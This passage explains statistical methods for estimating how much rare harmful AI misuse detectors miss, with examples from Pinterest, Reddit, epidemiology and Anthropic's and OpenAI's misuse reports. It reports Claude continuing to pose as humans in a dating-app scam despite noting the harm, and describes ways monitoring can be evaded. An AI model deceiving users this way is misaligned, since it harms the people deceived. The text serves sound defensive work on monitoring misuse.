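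$$n=\frac{r(1-r)}{w^2\,\pi}$$

labels, where the standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For a recall of 90% and a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, that is 14,400 labels when one conversation in a hundred is harmful, and 144 million when one in a million is.

*Risk-weighted sampling* makes each label more informative. The company samples suspicious conversations more often, then gives each one less weight in the estimate to compensate. Auditors who sample by the dollar also use unequal probabilities, but they base them on each invoice's recorded value. An AI company has to base them on detector scores, which may be wrong, so it needs to know how a wrong score affects the estimate.

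### Unequal chances without bias

For example, a detector might give each of five conversations, two of them harmful, a weight based on how suspicious it looks. The chance of drawing a conversation is its weight divided by the total weight, 10.

| Conversation | Weight | Chance per draw | Harmful? | Conversations it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50% | Yes | 2 |
| B | 2 | 20% | Yes | 5 |
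| C | 1 | 10% | No | 10 |
| D | 1 | 10% | No | 10 |
| E | 1 | 10% | No | 10 |

The last column is one divided by the chance. In 1943 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz used this idea to estimate a total from $m$ draws:

$$\hat T=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of drawing the conversation picked on draw $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that conversation is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With a single draw, the estimate is 2 with probability 0.5 (A), 5 with probability 0.2 (B) and 0 otherwise. Its average is $0.5\times2+0.2\times5=2$, the true number of harmful conversations. This works for any set of chances, as long as the company knows them and none is zero, because a conversation that comes up twice as often counts for half as much each time.

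The weights do affect how far a typical estimate lands from the truth. In this example, the variance of a single draw is 3, compared with 6 if all five conversations had an equal chance of being drawn, so the weighted design needs half as many draws for the same precision. If the detector had misjudged the second harmful conversation and given it a weight of 1, the estimate would still be unbiased, with an average of 2, but its variance would be 6.8, which is worse than with equal chances.

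The *effective sample size*, a measure that the statistician Leslie Kish devised, shows how much precision uneven weights may be costing. If four draws produce A, A, B and C, they stand for 2, 2, 5 and 10 conversations. The estimated share of harm is $(2+2+5)/(2+2+5+10)$, or 47%, against a true 40%. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares:

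$$\frac{(2+2+5+10)^2}{2^2+2^2+5^2+10^2}=\frac{361}{133}\approx 2.7$$

By this measure, the four draws are worth about 2.7 equal-chance draws, because C counts for more than the other three together.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) gives a rule for how strongly a conversation's chance of selection should rise with suspicion. If the company has a good estimate of each conversation's probability of harm, $q$, and all labels cost the same, the best chance of selection is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. For rare harm this is almost exactly $\sqrt{q}$, so a conversation that is a hundred times as likely to be harmful should have only ten times the chance of selection. A steeper increase would gain little on the suspicious conversations and would give a very large weight in the estimate to the rare harmful conversation with a low score.

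Yue also reserves at least a tenth of the labels after the first batch for equal-chance draws. This keeps the variance to at most about ten times what equal-chance sampling would give, even if the scores are useless. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest a similar mixture so that a company can reuse the labels to measure something else later.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used risk-weighted sampling every day for more than a year to measure how much of what people view breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It gives each post $j$ the weight

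$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\varepsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views that day and $s_j$ is a risk score from the models that enforce Pinterest's rules. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly views and risk count, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps every post's chance above zero. A post without a score gets the day's median, so new posts stay in the draw.

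Pinterest can sample its posts without holding them all in memory. For each post, the system picks a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, computes $-\ln(U)/w_j$, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. An AI company could use the same method on conversations as they arrive. It could set $C_j$ to 1 for every conversation, or to the number of people likely to read the output.

A language model then labels the sampled posts, using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Pinterest uses the risk score only to choose which posts the model labels. Typical budgets are 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, which is enough to detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the measured rate. Pinterest also stores each sampled post's views by country, page and post age, so it can make separate estimates for each of these groups from the same sample.

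In three policy areas, adding the risk score to the weights increased the share of labels that found a violation by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times. Pinterest keeps the actual rates secret, so Dobi and colleagues tested precision on a simulated platform with 300,000 posts, about 0.5% of them violations, and 10,000 labels per estimate. This table restates their results relative to sampling by views alone:

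| Risk exponent $\gamma$ | Width of the 95% confidence interval | Effective sample size, as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 54% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 8% |
| 4 | 157% | 1% |

An exponent of 1 makes the interval about 46% narrower. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, sampling by views alone would need about 34,000 labels to get an interval this narrow. The saving in labels is slightly smaller than the increase in violations found, from 0.5% of labels to 1.9%, because each extra violation has less weight in the estimate.

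With an exponent of 4, a fifth of the labeled posts are violations, but the interval is more than 50% wider than with no risk weighting. A post with a score of 0.9 is then about 6,600 times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.1 and the same number of views, compared with nine times at an exponent of 1. Nearly all the violations found have high scores and carry little weight in the estimate. When a low-scoring violation is sampled, it dominates that day's estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations. The best value depends on the score's scale, and an exponent of 2 did well here partly because the simulated probability of a violation rises much faster than the score.

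The effective sample size is a poor guide by itself because it doesn't account for how many violations the sample contains. A drop to 43% would suggest an interval about 50% wider, but the actual interval was much narrower. When the researchers made the simulated score much worse at telling violations from other posts, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average and the interval widened by 63%, but the effective sample size barely changed. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations found.

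### Sample sizes for the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that platforms should report precision and recall. As an illustration, they built a keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate on a set of news comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They then asked how many comments people would have to label to measure recall reliably.

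Their method is stratified sampling, a simpler relative of Pinterest's. A classifier scores every comment that is still visible, and the researchers divide the comments into groups, or *strata*, by score. They label a random sample from each stratum and combine the results in proportion to the strata's sizes:

$$\hat\pi=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat\pi_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of comments in stratum $h$, $N$ is the total number of comments, and $\hat\pi_h$ is the share of sampled comments in the stratum that break the rule. As with Pinterest's score, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A small pilot sample in each stratum shows where labels vary most, and those strata get more of the remaining labels.

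Wei and colleagues tried this on personal attacks in six Reddit communities. The table gives the number of labels needed to estimate the share of visible comments that are attacks, with 95% confidence that the estimate is within a fifth of the true share.

| Community | Estimated share of attacks | Random sample | Stratified sample | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% |
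| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 33% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 30% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% |

The classifier was trained on a seventh community, so these savings held even when the subject changed. The results also showed that, even if every comment moderators removed had been a personal attack, they would have caught only about 10% of the personal attacks on r/politics, compared with 84% on r/legaladvice.

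Pinterest and Reddit are content platforms, though, and the harms they measure are far more common than grave misuse of AI. Personal attacks on r/legaladvice are 15,000 times as common as harmful conversations on the hypothetical service, and even the rarest positives in Marchant and Rubinstein's experiments were about one in 3,400. When harm is rare, Wei and colleagues' formula for a random sample requires about $96/\pi$ labels to reach the precision in the table, where $\pi$ is the prevalence. That is about 96,000 labels at a prevalence of 0.1% and 96 million at one in a million. A 42% reduction would still leave 56 million. With Pinterest's best improvement, 11.4 times as many violations per label, a team labelling 10,000 conversations a day would find a harmful one every nine days instead of every hundred, which is a useful gain but far too few to track a daily rate.

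### Errors in the labels

Everything so far treats the labels as correct. If the labeller has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share it labels harmful is

$$\pi_{\text{measured}}=r\pi+f(1-\pi)$$

If 1,000 of a million conversations (0.1%) are harmful, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will correctly flag 900 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. More than half of the flagged conversations are then false positives, and the measured prevalence is nearly double the true one. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false positives, and treat any sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the posts that caused it.

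Risk weighting can let a single labelling mistake greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the hypothetical service labels 10,000 conversations, one of which had only a 1 in 500 million chance of being picked on each draw. If the labeller wrongly calls that conversation harmful, the estimate rises by 50,000 harmful conversations. Before anyone relies on the total, a person should recheck every positive with a large weight and some of the negatives, because correcting only the false positives would bias the estimate downwards.

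In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for imperfect tests, which solves the equation above for the true prevalence:

$$\pi=\frac{\pi_{\text{measured}}-f}{r-f}$$

In the first example, $(0.19\%-0.1\%)/(90\%-0.1\%)$ recovers the true 0.1%. The correction works well if $r$ and $f$ are known, but the company has to estimate both by checking the labeller against trusted judgements. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In the study that checked the test's accuracy, only 32 participants did not have HIV, and one of them tested positive. The correction reduces the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of people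 without HIV in the accuracy study.

The result can also be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge with a false-positive rate of 3.2% and had to set the answer to zero whenever the judge's measured rate was lower than that. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that people often treat the error rates as exact when they aren't. Their example, based on a Spanish COVID-19 survey, assumes that 5% of participants tested positive. The test's estimated false-positive rate was zero but could plausibly have been 3.5%. With the estimated recall of 82%, the corrected prevalence is 6.1% if the false-positive rate is zero and 1.9% if it is 3.5%.

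When only one in a million conversations is harmful, these problems make the correction useless. As with raw flag counts, a tiny error in the assumed false-positive rate exceeds the true prevalence. If the hypothetical service assumes that its labeller's false-positive rate is 0.1% when it is actually 0.099%, the corrected prevalence is minus 10 in a million. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.5 in a million, people would have to check about 15 billion harmless conversations, equal to all of the service's traffic for five months.

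Correcting an estimate with error rates from another setting can make it less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied AI judges that grade other models' answers, and used a judge's error rates on one model to correct the scores of two. When the judge was much better at grading one model than the other, the corrected comparison could be further from the truth than the raw one. On a set of biology questions, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

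Yue found a similar failure that reversed a trend. In 1.25 million news comments, human ratings showed toxicity falling slightly as replies got deeper, by 0.12 percentage points per level. Labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 showed it rising by 0.93 points per level, because the model tended to mistake the word "you" for hostility and deeper replies use it more. Correcting for the model's overall error rates increased the false rise to 2.02 points. An AI company that compares harm between languages or products could make the same mistake if its labeller makes more errors in some of them.

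A better approach is to have people label a subsample with known chances and use their labels to correct the model's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses an estimator of this kind, which for a total is

$$\hat T=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j+\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{c_i}$$

The first sum is the number of conversations the model labels harmful. The second sum covers the conversations $S$ that people also checked. For each one, it adds the human label $y_i$ minus the model's label $\hat y_i$, divided by the chance $c_i$ that a person would check that conversation. The estimate is right on average however bad the model is. Kim calculates that when the model's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 2,000 model ratings and 65 human ratings are as good as 200 human ratings.

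When harm is rare, the model's labels save almost no human labelling if every conversation has an equal chance of being checked by a person. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate explains less than 0.1% of the variation in which conversations are harmful, because nearly all its flags are wrong. By Kim's formula, its labels could then replace fewer than one human label in a thousand. The model's judgement is much more useful for choosing which conversations people check.

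### How low recall could be

Suppose the detector on the hypothetical service flags 50,000 conversations a day. Reviewers label 5,000 of them at random and find 9 harmful, so they estimate that 90 of all the flagged conversations are harmful. With only 9 finds, the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 170. They also label 5,000 of the 99.95 million unflagged conversations at random and find none harmful. By the rule of three, the unflagged traffic could still contain about 60,000 harmful conversations. Recall could therefore be 100%, or it could be 0.15% (90 out of about 60,090).

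Labelling the other 45,000 flags would settle the number of harmful flagged conversations, but the lowest plausible recall would hardly change. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the unflagged traffic, so extra labels should go there. Dividing that traffic by detector score can help:

| Score of unflagged conversations | Number a day |
|---|---|
| Just below the flagging threshold | 500,000 |
| Middling | 9.45 million |
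| Low | 90 million |

If reviewers use all 5,000 unflagged labels on the top stratum and again find nothing, that stratum probably contains no more than 300 harmful conversations. With 90 caught, recall would be at least 23% if the other two strata contain no harm, but nobody has checked them. A harmful conversation that the detector doesn't recognise at all would get a low score and be among the 90 million.

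Without an assumption about the low scores, moving labels to suspicious strata weakens the guarantee. In the worst case, all the missed harm is in the stratum with the fewest labels for its size, and taking labels from that stratum raises the upper limit on its harm. Assuming that harm is no more common at lower scores isn't enough. The clean sample from the top stratum limits its rate of harm to 0.06%, but the lower strata could have the same rate, so the total could still be 60,000.

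The company has to assume how *much* rarer harm is at low scores. If the middle stratum's rate is at most a tenth of the top stratum's, and the low stratum's rate is at most a hundredth of the top stratum's, the limit falls to about 1,400 missed conversations and recall is at least 6%. All of this fortyfold improvement on 0.15% comes from the assumption, so a report that gives only the 6% would be misleading.

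Language models allow a more convincing design. Suppose 7 of the day's 10 missed conversations fall in the stratum just below the threshold, which contains 500,000 conversations. A model could read them all for $5,000, at one cent each. If it marks 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the rest, human reviewers would read about 5,000 marked conversations, the same number as before, and find about 6 of the 7 misses. Over a month they would find nearly 190, enough to estimate the stratum's misses to within about 15% if the company knows the model's recall.

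The model could read a million random conversations a day from the low-scoring stratum for $10,000. If people check everything it marks and find no harm in a month, the stratum probably contains at most 10 harmful conversations a day. This estimate again assumes that the model's recall is 90%, this time on harmful conversations that the first detector scored as safe. That assumption is much weaker than assuming that low scores mean safety, but the company still has to test it.

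### Planting known cases

Instead of waiting for real harm, the company can test a detector by planting conversations that staff know are harmful in the live pipeline, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many are flagged. Airport security does something similar when X-ray machines project images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage. If the detector flags 180 of 200 planted conversations, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of conversations planted, not on how rare real harm is, so the method works just as well when one conversation in a million is harmful as when one in a hundred is.

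Planting tests the whole route from conversation to reviewer, so it can reveal when a good detector is badly connected. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, with a language model judging its conversations and an automated gate meant to stop faulty ones. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. In a larger batch of 220, the judge recorded a suspected fault in 125 conversations, but nobody had connected its quality judgements to the gate. A few planted faults would have exposed this problem on the first day. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true fault rate from such a gate, because if the gate never flags anything, its recall and false-positive rate are both zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

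Planted cases, like any artificial test, include only what someone thought of. Suppose they resemble 70% of real harm, and the detector catches 90% of that kind but only 20% of the rest. The test would show a recall of 90%, but the true figure is 69%. Past cases that a detector caught also overstate its recall, because they are the kind it can catch. Cases found through outside tips are better test material. Planted cases can also understate recall if testers make them unusually difficult.

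Planted cases can also test labellers. Pinterest's nearest equivalent is its *gold sets*, which are posts that policy experts have already judged. Pinterest checks its labelling model against them before it launches a measurement and periodically afterwards. In one policy area, recall on the same gold set differed by 18 percentage points between the best and worst models, so switching models without a check could easily look like a change in user behaviour. Pinterest also has people check a random part of each day's sample, because error rates on a convenient test set may not match those on live posts.

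The company has to secretly tag every planted conversation and remove it before estimating prevalence. Leaving in 200 of them would triple the hypothetical service's daily count of serious harm.

### Capture–recapture between detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. The tagged share of the second batch is an estimate of the share of all the fish that were caught the first time. Epidemiologists apply the same *capture–recapture* method to lists of patients, and it works with any two detectors that find cases independently.

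Suppose detector A finds 40 confirmed harmful conversations, detector B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. A found 12 of B's 30, or 40%. If A also found 40% of all harmful conversations, its 40 cases imply a total of 100:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{40\times 30}{12}=100$$

Here $m$ is the number of conversations on both lists. Together the detectors found 58 different conversations, so both missed about 42. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

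The calculation assumes that a conversation's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. Two AI detectors probably violate this, since both find blatant cases easily and both may have learned from the same labels. If this raised the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimate would fall to 60 even if the true total were still 100. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that such *positive dependence* makes the estimate too low, while negative dependence makes it too high. For example, if B reads only the conversations that A marked harmless, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high or impossible to compute, so both detectors have to examine the same traffic.

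Statisticians can model some of the dependence between lists if they have a third list. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, tested five such methods on simulated outbreaks of 5,000 cases, with three surveillance systems that overlapped in increasingly complicated ways. No method was unbiased in all eight scenarios. In the hardest scenario, methods that let earlier detection change the chance of later detection came within 20% to 30% of the true total. An error of that size would be acceptable for AI misuse, where a random sample can narrow recall only to between 0.15% and 100%. But the researchers knew how their simulated lists depended on each other, whereas an AI company would have to guess.

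Adding more lists doesn't help count harm that every detector misses. If 100 harmful conversations are detectable and neither A nor B can detect another 200, the formula still gives about 100. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, merged into one list the administrative records that were expected to depend on each other, then used an estimator designed to give a lower bound. An AI company should probably also treat its result as a minimum.

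Planted cases and capture–recapture both tend to overestimate recall because they miss the harm that is hardest to recognise. If both suggest a recall of 90%, their agreement is weak evidence. The second list in capture–recapture is much more useful if it comes from something unlike a text classifier, such as reports from victims, tips from other companies or payment records that point to fraud. Such a list may contain only a few dozen cases a year, but if the detectors had flagged only a third of them, the company would know that 90% was far too high for harm of that kind.

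## Combining evidence across conversations and accounts

Some harmful work looks innocent when each conversation is reviewed alone. In its September report, Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who asked Claude for supplier lists, price quotes and tender documents, all of which looked mundane. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings for a director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who had read those briefings would see the request for German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields) as a possible attempt to evade the controls.

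### Many requests, many chances

A serious project usually takes many requests, and each one gives a detector another chance. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from an AI safety group, argues on this basis that fairly weak detectors could prevent catastrophic misuse. It imagines a separate service for biology questions, where users prove their identity and people read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. Suppose this catches any one harmful request with only 5% probability, and a weapons project takes 100 requests. The chance of catching the user before the project is finished is then

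$$1-(1-0.05)^{100}=99.4\%$$

With 200 requests it is over 99.9%, and the monitoring would catch half of such users by their 14th request.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, which they probably aren't. A detector that doesn't recognise an organism's name, or handles a language badly, may miss every request in a project. The table varies only the pattern of misses, with each user making 200 harmful requests and average recall fixed at 5% per request.

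| How the 5% recall is spread | Share of users caught |
|---|---|
| Every request has its own 5% chance | 99.996% |
| The detector catches or misses whole conversations of five requests | 87% |
| Half of users have a 10% chance per request, the rest none | 50% |
| One user in ten has a 50% chance per request, the rest none | 10% |
| The detector catches one user in twenty every time, the rest never | 5% |

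A company therefore can't calculate its recall on whole projects from its recall on single requests, and has to test whole projects instead. Redwood Research proposes having biology and AI experts attempt about 50 varied requests and checking that the monitoring nearly always catches them.

The argument also depends on how many requests a project needs and how many people attempt one. The essay assumes a biological weapon would take hundreds or thousands of requests, but acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough. With ten requests, the chance of catching the user falls to 40%. If 200 people each attempt a 100-request project, there is about a 70% chance that at least one avoids being caught. To address this, the essay proposes that the company commit in advance to shutting down the service or greatly strengthening monitoring if more than three FBI investigations are open.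 It accepts weaker monitoring for cybercrime, where a few missed requests matter less because AI adds to the damage mostly by making attacks cheaper.

This approach suits a small specialised service much better than a general one. Reading 0.1% of traffic would mean 1,000 reviews a day for a biology service that receives a million daily requests, but 500,000 for the hypothetical service with 500 million daily exchanges.

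Extra chances to detect misuse also don't help if the messages contain no evidence of it. Anthropic found a China-based studio that used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. In a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A monitor that collected such remarks across the account might have found enough evidence to start an investigation.

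### The odds for one account

To judge an account, an analyst can start with the odds that it is harmful and multiply them by the strength of each piece of evidence. If $k$ conversations have flags and the errors are independent, then

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ flags}=\text{prior odds}\times\left(\frac{r}{f}\right)^k$$

For the example detector, $r/f$ is 900. If the starting odds are one in a million, two flags raise them to 0.81 to 1, a probability of 45%, and three flags raise the probability to 99.9%. At the rate of 10 harmful accounts in a million from the earlier monthly example, two flags would give 89%.

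In that example, the hypothetical service has 60 million accounts a month with 50 conversations each. Of those accounts, 600 are harmful, with five harmful conversations each. The next table shows what happens if the service investigates only accounts that reach a minimum number of flags.

| Flags required in a month | Harmful accounts found | Harmless accounts included | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
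| 1 | 600 | 2.9 million | 0.02% |
| 2 | 600 | 71,000 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 595 | 1,100 | 34% |
| 4 | 551 | 13 | 98% |

These results are surprisingly good for a detector whose individual flags are nearly always false, but they assume that every account has the same number of conversations and that false flags are independent.

Accounts differ widely in volume, and the formula above ignores the conversations that the detector passed. A harmless user with 1,000 conversations would get one false flag on average and has a 26% chance of two or more. A harmful account with 1,000 conversations, two of them harmful, would get about 2.8 flags on average. The chance of exactly two flags is about 37% for the harmful account and 18% for the harmless one. Two flags in 1,000 conversations therefore only double the odds that an account is harmful, whereas two flags in two conversations multiply them by 810,000.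 Account scores have to allow for volume, but a large account's ordinary traffic shouldn't cancel out a flag for something grave, because even one conversation about a pandemic pathogen is worth reading, whoever sent it.

Repeated false flags are a worse problem. A security engineer does the same kind of work every day, so whatever caused the first false flag will cause more. If half of the engineer's later conversations trigger the detector, a second flag multiplies the odds that the account is harmful by only $0.9/0.5$, or 1.8. After two flags, the chance of harm is then about one in 600, not 45%.

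A small group of such users can make the four-flag rule far less precise. Suppose 1% of the hypothetical service's accounts belong to people whose harmless conversations trigger the detector 5% of the time, and the rate for the other 99% is about 0.05%. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but about 144,000 harmless accounts would collect four or more flags in a month, and the rule's precision would fall from 98% to 0.4%.

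A different kind of evidence is usually more useful than another flag of the same kind. For the engineer, it could be proof that a client authorised the test. Sometimes that evidence is in a conversation that no detector would flag. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran romance scams on men in Indonesia. A few of the network's users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

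The kind of activity may also indicate risk better than the amount. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) assigned a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. The score combines the user's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential damage. The number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score ($r=0.27$). One account group with the maximum score used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The 54 accounts that used Claude for *lateral movement* (moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

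That is a good reason not to rank accounts by how many techniques they use, but it doesn't show how to tell attackers from honest professionals. Every account in the study had already been banned, and testers hired to break into a network also practise lateral movement. The scores also come partly from Anthropic's own classifiers and investigators, so they are not an independent measure of risk.

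### Grouping by topic and by account

Someone has to decide which conversations to read together. Clio, Anthropic's system for finding themes in traffic, groups them by topic across many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe five steps:

1. A language model extracts facts about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. Software counts simpler things, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model turns the description of the task into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
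3. An algorithm called *k-means* sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary, leaving out private details.
5. Clio arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map.

The third step tries to make the total squared distance from each embedding $x_i$ to the centre of its cluster, $\mu_{c(i)}$, as small as possible:

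$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Clio was 94% accurate on synthetic conversations, compared with 5% for random guessing, so its grouping clearly works for broad topics. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the rule that discards small clusters and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. This makes Clio more useful against small groups, but a single harmful conversation can still go unnoticed among harmless ones on the same subject. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically on the basis of a cluster. In one case, staff investigated a large cluster in which many accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and concluded that the accounts were coordinated.

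Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, but the classifiers wrongly flagged people improving their CVs, programmers asking security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics. All three groups are likely to return with similar requests and so collect repeated false flags. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

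The comparison treats Claude's concern scores as the truth, so it can't reveal anything that both Claude and the classifiers missed. It also averages scores across each cluster. If one conversation in a cluster of 10,000 had the highest score and the rest had the lowest, the average would be only 0.0004 above the lowest score. The correlation supports using Clio to find whole categories of error, but it provides almost no evidence about recall on rare cases.

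Clio is cheap enough to run widely. At its published cost, covering all of the hypothetical service's traffic would take about $49,000 a day.

Anthropic built a second system that groups conversations by user. The company used it to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer, which launched in October 2024, because a request to click a button could come from a software tester or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the system. A language model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world results. The model can then read hundreds of these summaries at once and write a report on the user's overall activity that assigns a level of harm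 and cites specific interactions. If a reviewer thinks the report indicates a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's others.

The random sample is a good safeguard against a report that cites only the worst examples. Because the model has instructions to flag anything overtly harmful, the system can also detect harms that nobody listed. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

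When staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. Even at that accuracy, a report based on 200 interactions would rely on about eight inaccurate summaries. An error also matters more if it affects the detail that connects the others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole accounts highly reliable in practice, but they reported no recall figure for them and acknowledged that their quality is harder to measure.

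Neither system alone is enough for a campaign that spreads its tasks across many accounts. Clio may put the tasks in different clusters, and a report on one account leaves out the others. Investigators first have to link the accounts, then summarise them together. This requires stored conversations, which was Anthropic's argument for its 30-day retention rule.

### How investigations began

The best-known case of harm visible only across a series of requests is a spying campaign from 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually detected the attack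 because it was sustained, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The case supports the argument for examining many requests together, but detection came too late to stop the attackers from breaking into a handful of their targets.

Several cases in the September report began in other ways:

| Operation | What Claude was asked for | How Anthropic found it |
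|---|---|---|
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Pieces of flight-control software | Its own investigations into suspected weapons work |
| Virus researchers linked to a military institute | A grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Its biology classifier blocked a request |
| Fake grassroots politics in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | A tip from OpenAI |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | A tip from investigators at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner |

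In the Yemen case, no single session revealed the group's full intent, but the wider record made it much clearer. The group test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours of an apparent failure, returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong.

The chikungunya case shows why a company should investigate even after a successful block. The classifier had stopped every exchange about the grant, but Anthropic still investigated who was asking. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions Anthropic doesn't serve.

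OpenAI's investigations also tend to start small. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) started with some AI-generated social media posts, which led to a supposed expert institute in Israel, with a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. In October, OpenAI reported on another front organisation, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that its local employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. They produced much of its published research. Their conversations with an AI could have been entirely honest, and a company that judged each account by its content alone would have had no reason to suspect them.

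Published cases show how some operations work, but they can't be used to estimate recall, because they include only operations that somebody caught and a company chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. If it had caught ten campaigns, the report would look the same whether the true number was 12 or 1,000. The mix of discovery methods is misleading for the same reason. Two of the nine influence operations in the report came to light through outside tips, but the nine exclude any that neither Anthropic nor an outsider noticed.

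A targeted search can show how much activity the published cases leave out. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 separate biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. The count doesn't measure recall, because the search covered only institutions that Anthropic already knew to look for.

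### Several accounts and several companies

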